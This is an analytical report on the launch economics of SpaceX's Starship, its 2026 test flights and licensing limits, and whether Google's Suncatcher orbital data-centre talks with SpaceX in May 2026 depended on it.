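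Google's 1 per cent is probably too low, at least for the early years, because it comes from a rocket that recovers only its booster and nose fairing. Early cost estimates for the Space Shuttle were much too low. In a 2024 interview with Pethokoukis, the space journalist Eric Berger recalled that the Shuttle's promoters told Congress in the 1970s it would carry payloads for $25 a pound, or about $55 per kilogram, in the money of the time. It ended up costing about $25,000 a pound. Thousands of people had to check the heat-resistant tiles and other equipment after every flight. Starship also has tiles, and Berger said it was not yet clear how quickly SpaceX could reuse them.

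### Lost vehicles and discarded stages

Starships built for a hundred flights will average fewer if some are lost early. With a 1 per cent chance of losing the vehicle on each flight, the average is about 63 flights, and the cost rises from $17 to about $20 per kilogram. With a 5 per cent chance, the average is 20 flights and the cost is about $35. That is still far below $200, so Starship could be much less safe than an airliner and still carry satellites cheaply.

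A launch would cost far more if SpaceX could not reuse the upper stage at all. The satellite analyst Tim Farrar thinks the cost might then be as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram with a 100-tonne load, according to *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). The article also says SpaceX acknowledged for the first time in its prospectus that it could launch its next Starlink satellites without full reuse. Starship could therefore become useful to SpaceX well before it is cheap enough for Google.

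Farrar's $1,000 may be too high for a mature rocket. If the upper stage accounts for half of the $90 million and SpaceX uses each booster ten times, a flight would cost about $52 million, or $516 per kilogram at 100 tonnes. Without a heat shield or landing propellant, the upper stage could also carry more. Jones and colleagues list 250 tonnes for a partly reusable Starship, compared with 150 for a fully reusable one. At 250 tonnes, the cost would be about $206 per kilogram. That is close to Google's threshold, but SpaceX would want to charge more than its cost to make a profit.

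Farrar also points out that upper-stage production would limit how often Starship could fly. At the 180 launches a year in Google's forecast, SpaceX would have to build a new upper stage every two days.

### Paying for Starship's development

The formula leaves out the cost of developing Starship, on which SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion. Recovering $15 billion would add about $41 per kilogram if it were spread over the 368,000 tonnes in Google's forecast, or $300 per kilogram over 50,000 tonnes.

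SpaceX can't get that money back by refusing an order, so it could reasonably accept any price that covers the cost of the flight. But it is still spending on development. Its *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of its prospectus, reports $3 billion of research and development on Starship in 2025 and another $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. If this spending continued at $3 billion a year while Starship launched 10,000 tonnes a year, it would come to $300 per kilogram, five times Google's estimate of the launch cost after ten uses. If Starship launched 36,000 tonnes a year, which would take 180 full launches, the spending would come to $83 per kilogram.

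Starlink could pay for much of Starship's development. SpaceX's Connectivity division, which includes Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX needs Starship to launch its own satellites even if no one else buys a flight. Outside customers might therefore have to cover little of the development cost, though SpaceX's investors may still expect them to contribute.

### From cost to price

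A profit margin is a share of the price, so:

launch price = launch cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 75 per cent, the price is four times the cost, so a launch cost of $60 per kilogram becomes a price of $240, and $15 becomes $60. Using each Starship ten times would not be enough to reach the $200 threshold at that margin. SpaceX would have to either use each one about 12 times or lower its margin to about 70 per cent.

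SpaceX's real margin is uncertain. Live in the Future points out that the prospectus doesn't include the company's cost per Falcon 9 flight. The reported gap of about 80 per cent between Falcon 9's internal cost and its list price also has to cover overheads.

The results of Space, the SpaceX division that sells launches, suggest a lower figure. In 2025 it had revenue of $4,086 million and an operating loss of $657 million, after spending $3,004 million on Starship research and development. Without that spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $2,350 million, or 57 per cent of revenue. Starlink launches should not distort this much, because SpaceX counts them as part of the cost of the satellites, according to the prospectus as quoted by Live in the Future. Space also sells crewed flights and other services, so 57 per cent is only a rough guide to the margin on launches.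 At that margin, Starship's cost of $58 per kilogram after ten uses would mean a price of about $135 per kilogram.

The table shows how many times SpaceX would have to use each $90 million Starship to sell launches at $200 per kilogram.

| Payload and refurbishment | No margin | 50% margin | 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 t, 1% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 t, 1% | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 200 t, 15% | 4 | 19 | Never |
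| 100 t, 15% | 19 | Never | Never |

Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is fairly easy to reach if Starship carries 200 tonnes and needs little work between flights. If the payload stays at 100 tonnes and refurbishment is expensive, SpaceX could offer that price only by giving up nearly all its profit, even after dozens of flights.

### Would SpaceX pass the savings on?

At $200 per kilogram, a 200-tonne Starship launch would sell for $40 million. SpaceX would need a good reason to charge so little, because a Falcon 9 lists for nearly twice as much and carries less than a tenth of the payload when SpaceX recovers the booster.

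SpaceX's record with Falcon 9 is discouraging for customers hoping for lower prices. Berger recalls that the rocket originally sold for $60 million, and the list price has since risen by $14 million, even as SpaceX learned to refly boosters cheaply. According to New Space Economy, SpaceX first undercut older rockets, and then its stronger market position, better reliability and inflation allowed it to keep prices up and later raise them.

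Shared flights for small satellites followed the same pattern. SpaceX declined to explain one price increase publicly, and Payload attributed it to inflation and pricing power. Customers were waiting two years for a place, and the alternatives cost much more. In *SpaceX IPO*, an analysis for the consultancy Analysys Mason, Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026) also find that customers are becoming more dependent on SpaceX and that competitors face rising barriers.

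Most customers pay far more per kilogram than the usual Falcon 9 figures, because they pay for a whole rocket and don't fill it. Outside customers accounted for 43 of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches in 2025 but only 312 of the 2,213 tonnes launched, according to Charting the Rubicon. That averages 7.3 tonnes per launch, or about $9,600 per kilogram at the 2025 list price of $70 million. Some of those launches went to high orbits or carried crews, where mass is a poor measure of what the customer is buying. Google could pay much less per kilogram by launching many identical satellites at once, but it would have to design them to fill the rocket.

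Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect SpaceX's margins to fall as competitors such as Blue Origin enter the market. Even without competition, SpaceX might find a low price more profitable. For a company with no serious rivals, the most profitable margin is roughly:

margin = 1 ÷ price elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.33, the most profitable margin is 75 per cent of the price, so a launch that costs $58 per kilogram should sell for about $230 per kilogram. At an elasticity of 3, the most profitable margin is a third of the price, which is then about $86 per kilogram.

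Demand from orbital data centres could well be that elastic. Hardly anyone would build them at a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, but AI companies might pay to launch thousands of tonnes at $100. SpaceX could offer those customers a bulk discount and still charge more to launch a single scientific or military satellite, whose owner cares less about price. A bulk discount seems the most plausible way for Google to get a low price from SpaceX, which doesn't have to offer one.

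Until SpaceX has flights to spare, selling one to Google means delaying some of SpaceX's own satellites, so the price has to make up for the income those satellites would have earned. SpaceX's own computing business might therefore benefit from low launch costs for years before outside customers do.

### What SpaceX has promised

SpaceX hasn't promised outside customers a price close to $200 per kilogram. Its 2024 price sheet covers only the Falcon rockets. Jones and colleagues use a range of $10 million to $100 million per Starship launch, taken from Musk's 2022 statements.

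In its prospectus, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99 per cent, which would bring it to about $185 per kilogram. That is just under Google's threshold, but SpaceX gives no date and doesn't say whether it means its own cost or the customer's price. The same passage says that the first Falcon 9 reduced launch cost to about $2,700 per kilogram. New Space Economy traces this figure to a 2018 NASA paper that divided a list price of $62 million by a maximum payload of 22,800 kg. The $2,700 is therefore a price, and it applies to a later and much more powerful Falcon 9 than the first. If the $185 is also a price, a 75 per cent margin would require a launch cost of about $46 per kilogram. If it is a cost, the same margin would make the price $740 per kilogram.

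PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, expects full reuse to cut SpaceX's internal launch costs by about 80 per cent once Starship flies at scale. A Starlink flight now seems to cost roughly $900 per kilogram, so a cut of that size would bring the cost down to about $180. This is three times Google's estimate for ten uses, and at a price of $200 per kilogram, SpaceX's margin would be only 10 per cent.

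Musk is more optimistic. In November 2026 he told the investor Ron Baron that SpaceX expects eventually to deliver cargo to orbit for less than $100 per kilogram by reusing both stages, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026). The Next Web gives Starship's target as $10 to $100 per kilogram, assuming each vehicle flies a hundred times. The $10 figure looks unachievable at Google's fuel prices, because propellant and a hundredth of the vehicle's cost would already total $12.50 per kilogram with a 200-tonne load. The $100 figure is much easier to reach. A 200-tonne Starship with cheap refurbishment would need only six uses to bring SpaceX's cost down to $100 per kilogram, but 36 for SpaceX to charge that price with a 75 per cent margin.

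## How close is Starship to the vehicle the analysis assumes?

Starship is still well short of the vehicle assumed in Google's cost estimate. SpaceX first put a Starship into orbit in September 2026, and in November it caught an upper stage returning from orbit, which was probably the hardest single step towards full reuse. But SpaceX has never flown an upper stage twice, and the heaviest load Starship has carried is about a quarter of the one Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume.

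| | Google's estimate or forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 200 tonnes | About 52 tonnes |
| Recovery | Both stages | Each stage, but never both on one flight |
| Uses of each vehicle | 10, for a cost below $60 per kg | 2 for a booster, 1 for an upper stage |
| Work between flights | 1% of the cost of building the vehicle | No published figure |
| Launches a year | About 180 for ten years | 4 in 2026 |

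Google's researchers forecast launch prices for the mid-2030s, so their assumptions need not hold for the 2026 vehicle. Version 3, which SpaceX flies now, is designed to carry only 100 tonnes.

### From the first tests to the first catch

SpaceX calls the booster Super Heavy and the upper stage Starship, or simply Ship, and numbers each one it builds. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the company's prospectus, counts 11 test flights before version 3. None went into orbit. On Flights 5, 7 and 8, SpaceX caught the booster with two mechanical arms on the launch tower at Starbase, its site in south Texas (Smith, 2026, *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*). Version 2 could carry only 35 tonnes, and some of its upper stages caught fire. According to The Space Review, SpaceX redesigned the ship's propulsion system for version 3 partly to prevent these fires.

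Version 3 first flew on 22 May 2026, on Flight 12. Fortune (2026) reported that it is 408 feet (124 metres) tall and has 33 new engines on the booster. According to isstracker.pl's *SpaceX launches first Starship V3*, one of the ship's six engines failed on the way up, so the other five fired about a minute longer and got it close to the planned suborbital path. The ship released 20 dummy satellites and two test spacecraft with cameras. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, opened a mishap investigation. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026) reported that the FAA had closed it, which cleared the way for the next flight.

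On Flight 13, in July, SpaceX released working next-generation Starlink V3 satellites, but again on a suborbital path, so they had about 20 minutes to make contact before they fell back into the atmosphere. The ship splashed down intact in the Indian Ocean, whereas earlier ones had exploded at splashdown or broken up in the air. SpaceX called it the best re-entry yet, according to Fortune. *SpaceX's 13th Starship Test Launches Next-Gen Starlink Satellites* (Torres, 2026) reported that the booster's engines failed to relight on the way down, as they had in May.

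Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September and delivered 26 Starlink V3 satellites, meeting the schedule SpaceX had given investors for Starship to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. SpaceX planned a flight of about 10 hours (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*) but cut it short for safety (AP, 2026, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*). The ship still made a controlled landing in the Indian Ocean.

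Flight 15 took off on 13 November with Booster 22 and Ship 42. SpaceX wanted to catch both stages for the first time. The ship released another 26 satellites, orbited the Earth 14 times and came down between the tower's arms the next afternoon, 22.5 hours after launch. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) described it as the first recovery of a Starship from orbit.

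SpaceX lost the Flight 15 booster. After separating from the ship, a booster turns round and fires its engines to fly back to the launch site. SpaceX said that low fuel ended this booster's burn early, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). The booster diverted to the Gulf of Mexico. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, describes a splashdown there, while Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports an explosion over the water.

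SpaceX plans to launch Flight 16 no earlier than 16 December. On 6 December it released video of a test firing of all six of Ship 43's engines (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). The flight will use Booster 23 and carry 26 more Starlink V3 satellites (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). Both vehicles appear to be new, so the first reuse of an upper stage can't come before Flight 17.

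### Half a load

The 26 satellites on Flight 14 weighed about 52 tonnes, or two tonnes each, according to *Avec 52 tonnes en orbite lors de son 14e vol* (Lausson, 2026). By one way of counting, only the Saturn V and the Soviet Energia have launched heavier payloads, but version 3 of Starship should be able to carry about twice as much.

Even if each vehicle flew ten times and refurbishment were as cheap as Google's researchers assume, launching 52 tonnes at a time would cost SpaceX about $220 per kilogram, which is above the threshold even without any profit. If each vehicle flew only once, the cost would be about $1,760 per kilogram, roughly twice what SpaceX reportedly spends to launch Starlink satellites on a Falcon 9.

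SpaceX hasn't shown that Starship can lift 100 tonnes. Two flights with 52 tonnes don't rule it out, since a company testing a new rocket has good reasons to leave a margin. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* quotes a note in which the satellite analyst Tim Farrar called the full 100 tonnes "by no means a foregone conclusion." Flight 15 adds a little to that doubt, because the booster ran short of the propellant it needed for the trip home on a flight with about half the target load. The cause may be unrelated to payload, such as a leak or a faulty measurement, and SpaceX was still investigating in mid-November.

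SpaceX's plans for Starlink also require more lift than the company has demonstrated. TweakTown's *SpaceX to deploy model next-gen Starlink satellites on its new Starship launch* gives a figure of 60 Starlink V3 satellites per flight. At two tonnes each, they would weigh 120 tonnes, which is more than Starship version 3 is designed to carry, so SpaceX will presumably have to launch fewer satellites, make them lighter or wait for the bigger version of Starship.

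Even a half-empty Starship is very useful to SpaceX in the meantime. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reports SpaceX's claim that 26 of the new satellites add as much capacity to its network as about ten Falcon 9 launches of the current model. The 26 satellites weigh 52 tonnes, only about as much as three of those Falcon 9 launches carry, so most of the gain comes from better satellites. Google wouldn't get that benefit, because it would pay by the kilogram.

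### Why the heat shield decides the cost

A ship in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometres per second, so each kilogram of it carries about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, about seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. The ship has to lose almost all of that energy in the atmosphere. Most of the heat goes into the surrounding air, and heat-resistant tiles protect the steel hull from the rest. The booster turns back at a much lower altitude and speed, which is why SpaceX learned to recover boosters years before it tried to catch a ship.

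If the heat-shield tiles don't last, the ship can't fly again. Even if the rest of the rocket works well, building a new ship for each flight could by itself add about $450 per kilogram with a 100-tonne payload, if the ship accounts for half the cost of building a Starship.

A heat shield that survives but needs a lot of repair is also a problem, as it was for the Space Shuttle. Using the higher of Google's two refurbishment figures roughly doubles the cost per kilogram after ten uses with the same payload.

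SpaceX learned a good deal about the heat shield tiles during 2026. Six of the satellites it released on Flight 13 photographed the shield. Soon afterwards, *SpaceX Starship Has A Panel Gap Problem On Its Heat Shield* (Werner, 2026) reported trouble with gaps in it. SpaceX's engineers then spent several days inspecting Ship 40, apparently the ship from Flight 13, as it floated off Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. They took samples of the shield and planned improvements for later ships, according to a SpaceX statement quoted in *Post-recovery Starship Inspection* (David, 2026).

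The changes to the next two ships suggest that the engineers were worried about the heat shield. For Flight 14, SpaceX added fastenings to the tiles most likely to fall off during ascent, and dealt with places where plasma, the very hot gas around a returning ship, could get behind the tiles. Flight 15 kept both changes, and a large part of its shield also had curved tiles, which reduce heating in the gaps between them. Before bringing that ship back over land, SpaceX could check its shield with cameras on three of the satellites the ship had just released.

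Ship 42's return shows that the improved shield can protect a ship throughout its return from orbit to the tower. It is also the first ship back from orbit that SpaceX's engineers can examine on land, without seawater damage. Their findings would be the best available evidence on refurbishment, including how many tiles need replacing, how long the work takes and whether any of the hull overheated. SpaceX had apparently not published any of this by early December.

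One successful re-entry is also weak evidence that the same ship would survive its tenth, because cracks and worn fastenings can build up over several flights. The only way to find out is to fly the same ship again. Chris Quilty, who runs the research firm Quilty Space, said the open question about SpaceX's progress was "can they do it repeatedly?", according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*.

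### Flying the same vehicle again

SpaceX has more experience reusing boosters, but not much. It has caught three, all from the first version, and flown two of them again. Booster 14 flew in January 2025 and again in May, and Booster 15 flew in March and October. No version 3 booster has returned to the tower.

Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, a non-profit that promotes space exploration, thinks SpaceX has to cut the time between flights to a couple of days, "if not a day". Dreier was talking to ABC News about SpaceX's own plans, in ABC News' *SpaceX Starship Flight 15 could be a major step* (2026). Google's forecast needs less than that. The time between flights mostly determines how many vehicles SpaceX has to own:

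vehicles in rotation = launches per year × days between flights of the same vehicle ÷ 365

At 100 tonnes per flight, Google's learning curve requires about 370 launches a year for ten years. If each ship flew every two days, SpaceX would need two ships, plus spares. If each flew every 30 days, SpaceX would need about 30 ships, which would be expensive but not absurd for a company that wants to launch every day. At Booster 14's turnaround of about 130 days, it would need more than 130 boosters.

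The number of flights each vehicle survives determines how many SpaceX has to build. At 370 launches a year, it would have to build a ship about every ten days if each flew ten times, or about one a day if each flew only once. By early December 2026, it had launched four ships that year. Reaching ten uses therefore matters for production as well as cost, and SpaceX is much further from it with the ship than with the booster.

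### Four launches against 370

Starship's launch rate has barely changed since 2025, partly because version 3 wasn't ready until May 2026. SpaceX made five test launches in 2025 and four in 2026 by early December. It will make a fifth in 2026 if Flight 16 launches on time.

The gaps between flights are getting shorter, though. The two gaps between Flight 12 and Flight 14 averaged about 65 days. Flight 15 followed 46 days later, and Flight 16 is planned for 33 days after that, which Lausson points out would be the shortest gap in the programme. At that rate, SpaceX would launch 11 times a year.

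| | Starship launches a year, unless noted |
|---|---|
| 2026, to early December | 4 |
| One every 33 days | 11 |
| Current limit in Texas | 25 |
| Current limit in Texas plus the Florida plans | 145 |
| Falcon rockets in 2025 | 165 |
| Google's curve, 200 tonnes per flight | about 180 |
| Google's curve, 100 tonnes per flight | about 370 |
| Proposed limit in Texas | 456 |
| Google's curve, 52 tonnes per flight | about 710 |
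| Musk's target for 2030 | 10,000 |

Falcon 9 is the best guide to how fast a rocket's launch rate can grow, because it flies more often than any other. It first flew in 2010, and the Falcon family took 15 years to reach 165 launches in a year. To follow Google's curve, Starship would have to average more than twice that many launches a year over the next ten years, if each carried version 3's design load. Starship has some advantages that Falcon 9 lacked at first, including an experienced company, plenty of money and a huge backlog of SpaceX's own satellites to launch. But it is also much bigger and more complicated, and SpaceX can't fly it routinely until it can recover both stages.

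SpaceX's targets are far higher than Google's. It plans more than 100 Starship flights a year by 2028, according to Sacra's *Starship V3 Enables Orbital Data Centers*, and Elon Musk has spoken of 10,000 a year by 2030, or more than one an hour. isstracker.pl's *Starship underpins SpaceXs growth ambitions* reported that SpaceX says in its prospectus that later versions could lift up to a million tonnes a year. Given four flights in 2026, these targets are hopes more than forecasts. SpaceX could fall far short of them and still launch often enough for Google.

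Propellant supply is one limit on how often Starship can fly. If each launch burned the 5,200 tonnes that Google's estimate implies for the larger Starship, 370 launches a year would need about 1.9 million tonnes of propellant, including more than 400,000 tonnes of liquid methane. A road tanker carries perhaps 20 tonnes, so each launch would take about 260 tankers. SpaceX would have to rely on pipelines and on plants that make propellant near the pad. The Standard lists fuel and water supplies among the main obstacles to frequent flights, along with the heat shield.

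### What the launch sites allow

SpaceX is allowed to launch up to 25 Starships a year from Texas, but it launched only four from there in the first eleven months of 2026. For now, the difficulty of getting the rocket to work is limiting launches. The 25-launch cap would quickly become the limit if SpaceX started flying several times a month.

In October 2026 the FAA announced a review of SpaceX's proposal to raise the Texas limit in two steps, first to 100 launches a year and then to 456. The second step would come "within several years", according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). SpaceX would then launch only on weekdays, at an average of nearly two launches a day, and could land as many as 912 stages a year.

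The FAA hasn't approved any of this. *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* lists the proposal as still in scoping, when the agency asks the public what its environmental study should cover. The agency extended the comment deadline to 7 December 2026 after moving the public meetings online. A draft of the study comes next, followed by another round of comments.

The process may become faster, because a separate FAA proposal would let the agency waive the requirements of 13 federal laws when it licenses launches. One of them is the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the Texas study. Johnson (2026) criticises the proposal in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, arguing that environmental review is how people find out what rockets do to their surroundings. Johnson also notes that the FAA's projections of future traffic range from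 500 to 10,000 launches a year.

SpaceX is also preparing two sites in Florida. The FAA has advanced approval for up to 44 Starship launches a year from the first, pad 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center (NASASpaceflight, *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*, 2026). Bower (2026) reported in *Proposal* in October that SpaceX had applied for a licence for up to 76 a year from the second, Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral. With the 25 in Texas, that would allow 145 launches a year (NASASpaceflight gives 146). Forethought counted all 145 as approved, but SpaceX was evidently still seeking the licence for Complex 37. No Starship has flown from Florida yet, though by early December SpaceX had a booster ready to go there.

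At 145 launches a year, each carrying 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 25 years to launch the 370,000 tonnes in Google's forecast. If the FAA approves the whole Texas proposal, the three sites could handle 576 launches a year, and launching that mass would take a little over six years. To finish by the end of 2035, SpaceX would have to reach 576 launches a year by about the middle of 2029. With 200 tonnes per launch, it would have until late 2032 to reach that rate.

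Google has another reason to care about the Florida sites. Under the Texas proposal, rockets would leave on headings between 40 and 115 degrees clockwise from north, which means roughly from north-east to a little south of east. For a direct flight, the heading and the latitude of the launch site set the tilt of the orbit:

cos(tilt) = cos(latitude) × sin(heading)

Starbase is about 26 degrees north of the equator, so the steepest orbit a ship could reach directly would have a tilt of about 55 degrees. Suncatcher's sun-synchronous orbit, 650 km up, needs a tilt of about 98 degrees, which takes satellites almost over the poles. Changing an orbit's tilt by 43 degrees takes about 5.5 kilometres per second of extra speed, more than two thirds of the speed a satellite needs to stay in orbit. A Starship could not make that change and still carry a useful load.

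The 456 launches a year could therefore make Starship cheaper through practice and volume, but they would be of little direct use for putting Google's satellites into sun-synchronous orbit. SpaceX already flies Falcon 9s south from Florida to reach that kind of orbit. To launch Suncatcher on Starship, it would need permission to fly the much larger rocket the same way, or it would have to find another site.

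## What is known of the May 2026 talks, and was Starship central to them?

Google confirmed in May 2026 that it had discussed future Suncatcher launches with SpaceX, but nobody with direct knowledge of the talks has said publicly that they concerned Starship. Google's study gives it a good reason to want a rocket like Starship in the 2030s. In May, however, Google was still preparing its first test satellite, which a Falcon 9 could easily carry.

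### The reports of 12 May

The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks on 12 May 2026, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Google was negotiating a rocket-launch deal with SpaceX, and one of them said Google was also talking to other launch companies. SpaceX did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

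Google confirmed the talks the same day. A spokesperson told the Epoch Times, "We have been in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches" (McLaughlin, 2026, *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher*). Reuters reported the same confirmation in *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project* (2026).

Google did not name a rocket, a price, a number of satellites or a date. It also did not identify the "others" or say whether it was close to signing a contract or only asking for quotes.

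The best clue to what the talks covered is a Bloomberg story from June, published in The Straits Times as *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). It cites a person familiar with the matter who said in May that the companies were discussing the launch of Google's test products for orbital data centres. This is one anonymous source, and "test products" could mean anything from a single satellite to a few dozen, but it suggests that the talks were about early hardware and not a full constellation.

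That would fit the plan Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described to Fox News in November 2025. He said Google would put "tiny racks of machines" in satellites, test them and then scale up, and he expected orbital data centres to seem fairly normal in "a decade or so". The 81 satellites in Google's study only illustrate how a cluster could fly, but Heise's *Google is also apparently interested in SpaceX data centers in space* describes an 81-satellite constellation as Google's planned first step, which would be a much bigger order.

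### Where Starship comes up

The Journal and Reuters reports do not mention Starship. McLaughlin mentions it only in the background on SpaceX and its plans to launch the rocket thousands of times a year. The Journal and Reuters stories are short and could easily have left out the rocket's name, so its absence is weak evidence that Starship was not discussed.

Pichai's public remarks don't show whether Starship was central to the talks either. When Google announced Suncatcher, he credited SpaceX's advances in launch technology with making the project possible, according to LatestLY, but those advances could be Falcon 9's as easily as Starship's. In an earlier exchange about Willow, Google's quantum computing chip, Pichai suggested to Elon Musk that they might one day put a "quantum cluster in space with Starship", and Musk replied that it would probably happen, according to The Quantum Insider's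 *Willow Wows Elon Musk in X Exchange With Sundar Pichai*. Pichai had evidently thought of using Starship to launch Google's computers, but this was friendly banter about a different technology.

The bluntest statement that orbital computing depends on Starship comes from Philip Johnston of another company, Starcloud, who told investors, "If you don't think Starship's going to work, don't invest in us", according to Michigan Public (2026). Starcloud's whole business is orbital data centres, so it needs cheap launches much sooner than Google does.

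### The argument that Starship mattered

Without direct evidence, the case for Starship's importance has to be an inference from Google's study. It takes four steps:

1. Suncatcher needs a launch price of about $200 per kilogram to work at scale.
2. Falcon rockets can't reach that price, so Google needs a vehicle like Starship.
3. SpaceX was closer than anyone else to having one.
4. The May talks were about launching at scale.

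The target of $200 per kilogram is sound as a rough guide, but news reports sometimes make it look closer than it is. Michigan Public puts the current figure at about $1,000 per kilogram, which would require a fivefold drop. But $1,000 is near SpaceX's reported internal cost, and the price customers pay would have to fall much further.

Falcon rockets also have limited payload room, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out. This particularly affects Falcon Heavy, which can lift almost three times as much as Falcon 9 but normally uses the same size of nose fairing. If the 29 satellites on a typical Starlink flight roughly fill that fairing, launching them on a Falcon Heavy at its advertised price would cost about $5,800 per kilogram.

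More room would not be enough, though, because Falcon Heavy's price per kilogram is more than seven times the threshold even at its maximum load. Even if SpaceX made no profit on a Falcon 9 launch, the price would still be far above $200 per kilogram.

Google's researchers refer to "Starship-like launch vehicles", which leaves room for other rockets. They say competition with SpaceX from companies such as Blue Origin and Rocket Lab could make prices fall faster. The study therefore supports the need for a large, cheap, reusable rocket, but not necessarily one from SpaceX.

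Whether SpaceX was closest to such a rocket in May depends on what counts as progress. SpaceX was ahead on the features that matter most for a very low price. It had caught and reflown Starship boosters, and it was the only company testing a vehicle of that size with two reusable stages. But no Starship had yet reached orbit, and version 3 did not fly until ten days after the reports. Blue Origin's smaller New Glenn had already reached orbit and delivered payloads, although it discards its upper stage.

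Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad in late May and damaged the pad, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). The accident made SpaceX harder for Google to avoid, but it happened about two weeks after the talks became public, so it can't explain why Google began them.

### A few satellites or a constellation

The weakest step is the assumption that Google and SpaceX were discussing launches at scale, and the table shows how much the need for Starship depends on it. The table uses an illustrative weight of 300 kg for the prototype, and the weight and solar output of a current Starlink for later satellites. The Falcon prices are SpaceX's 2026 list prices, and each full Falcon 9 carries 29 satellites.

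| What Google launches | Mass | Falcon 9 flights | Cost on Falcon 9 | Cost at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 0.3 tonnes | Part of one | $2.1 million | $60,000 |
| A cluster of 81 satellites | 47 tonnes | 3 | $222 million | $9.3 million |
| One gigawatt of solar output | 20,500 tonnes | 1,230 | $91 billion | $4.1 billion |

The difference between the two prices is about $2 million for the prototype, which is negligible for Google, but about $87 billion for a gigawatt. Launching a gigawatt on Falcon would also take more than seven years at the 2025 rate, even if SpaceX launched nothing else, so a constellation of that size needs Starship or something like it.

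The 81-satellite cluster falls in between. It weighs 47 tonnes, slightly less than the load Starship carried into orbit in September 2026, so one Starship could in principle launch all of it. Three Falcon 9s could also do so, or perhaps four, since they carry less to Suncatcher's orbit than to the lowest orbits. The Falcon 9 launches would cost more than $200 million, which is far too much for a commercial system with about 2.3 megawatts of solar output but affordable for a research project at a company of Google's size.

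The May talks were probably about more than one prototype. SpaceX publishes the price of a place on a shared flight, so Google hardly needed to negotiate a deal to launch one small satellite. In November, Google ordered its first heavy-lift Suncatcher launch from Blue Origin (Beals 2026, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*). By then it was likely looking for rockets to carry a batch of satellites, and it may already have been doing so in May.

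There is no good evidence that the May talks depended on Starship, though it was probably important to Google's long-term interest in SpaceX. Starship would be an obvious candidate for a batch launched late in the decade, and Google very likely asked SpaceX about it at some point, but Google had other ways to launch a batch and chose one of them.

### Other reasons to talk to SpaceX

Google would have had to consider SpaceX even without Starship, because SpaceX dominates the launch market and already flies regular missions to sun-synchronous orbit. Talking to SpaceX also gives Google a price to use in negotiations with other launch providers.

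The companies also have close financial ties. Google invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, according to Heise, and Google executive Don Harrison sat on SpaceX's board when the talks became public. Google held 6.11 per cent of SpaceX at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) values a stake of that size at $122 billion if SpaceX is worth $2 trillion, the valuation it hoped to exceed in its initial public offering. SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 probably reduced the stake to about 5 per cent.

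Google's 5 per cent stake in SpaceX does not make launches much cheaper for it, because only about $5 of every $100 in launch profit belongs indirectly to Google. A launch deal could have a much larger effect on the value of the stake. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a deal that made SpaceX worth 1 per cent more would add about $1 billion to Google's stake, more than four times the cost of launching the 81-satellite cluster on Falcon 9. There is no sign that Google planned the talks for this reason, but as a shareholder it could gain from a deal that made little difference to Suncatcher.

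SpaceX had a more immediate reason to want Google as a customer. The Journal reported that orbital data centres were central to its pitch to investors, and the share sale was due on 12 June, a month after the talks became public. Whichever rocket carried the satellites, an order from Google would have helped SpaceX by suggesting that a serious technology company believed in the idea.

The two companies are also rivals in orbital computing. SpaceX has applied to US regulators to launch up to a million satellites and plans to test its own orbital data centres by 2028, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Musk's timeline is much shorter than Pichai's. In January 2026, he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (2026).

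On 6 May, six days before the Journal's report, Musk wrote that SpaceX "launches hundreds of satellites for competitors with fair terms and pricing". The post was about renting out computers, and Musk added that SpaceX could take them back from a customer whose AI harmed humanity. SpaceX couldn't take back a satellite it had already launched for Google, so in this respect buying a launch is safer for Google than renting computers.

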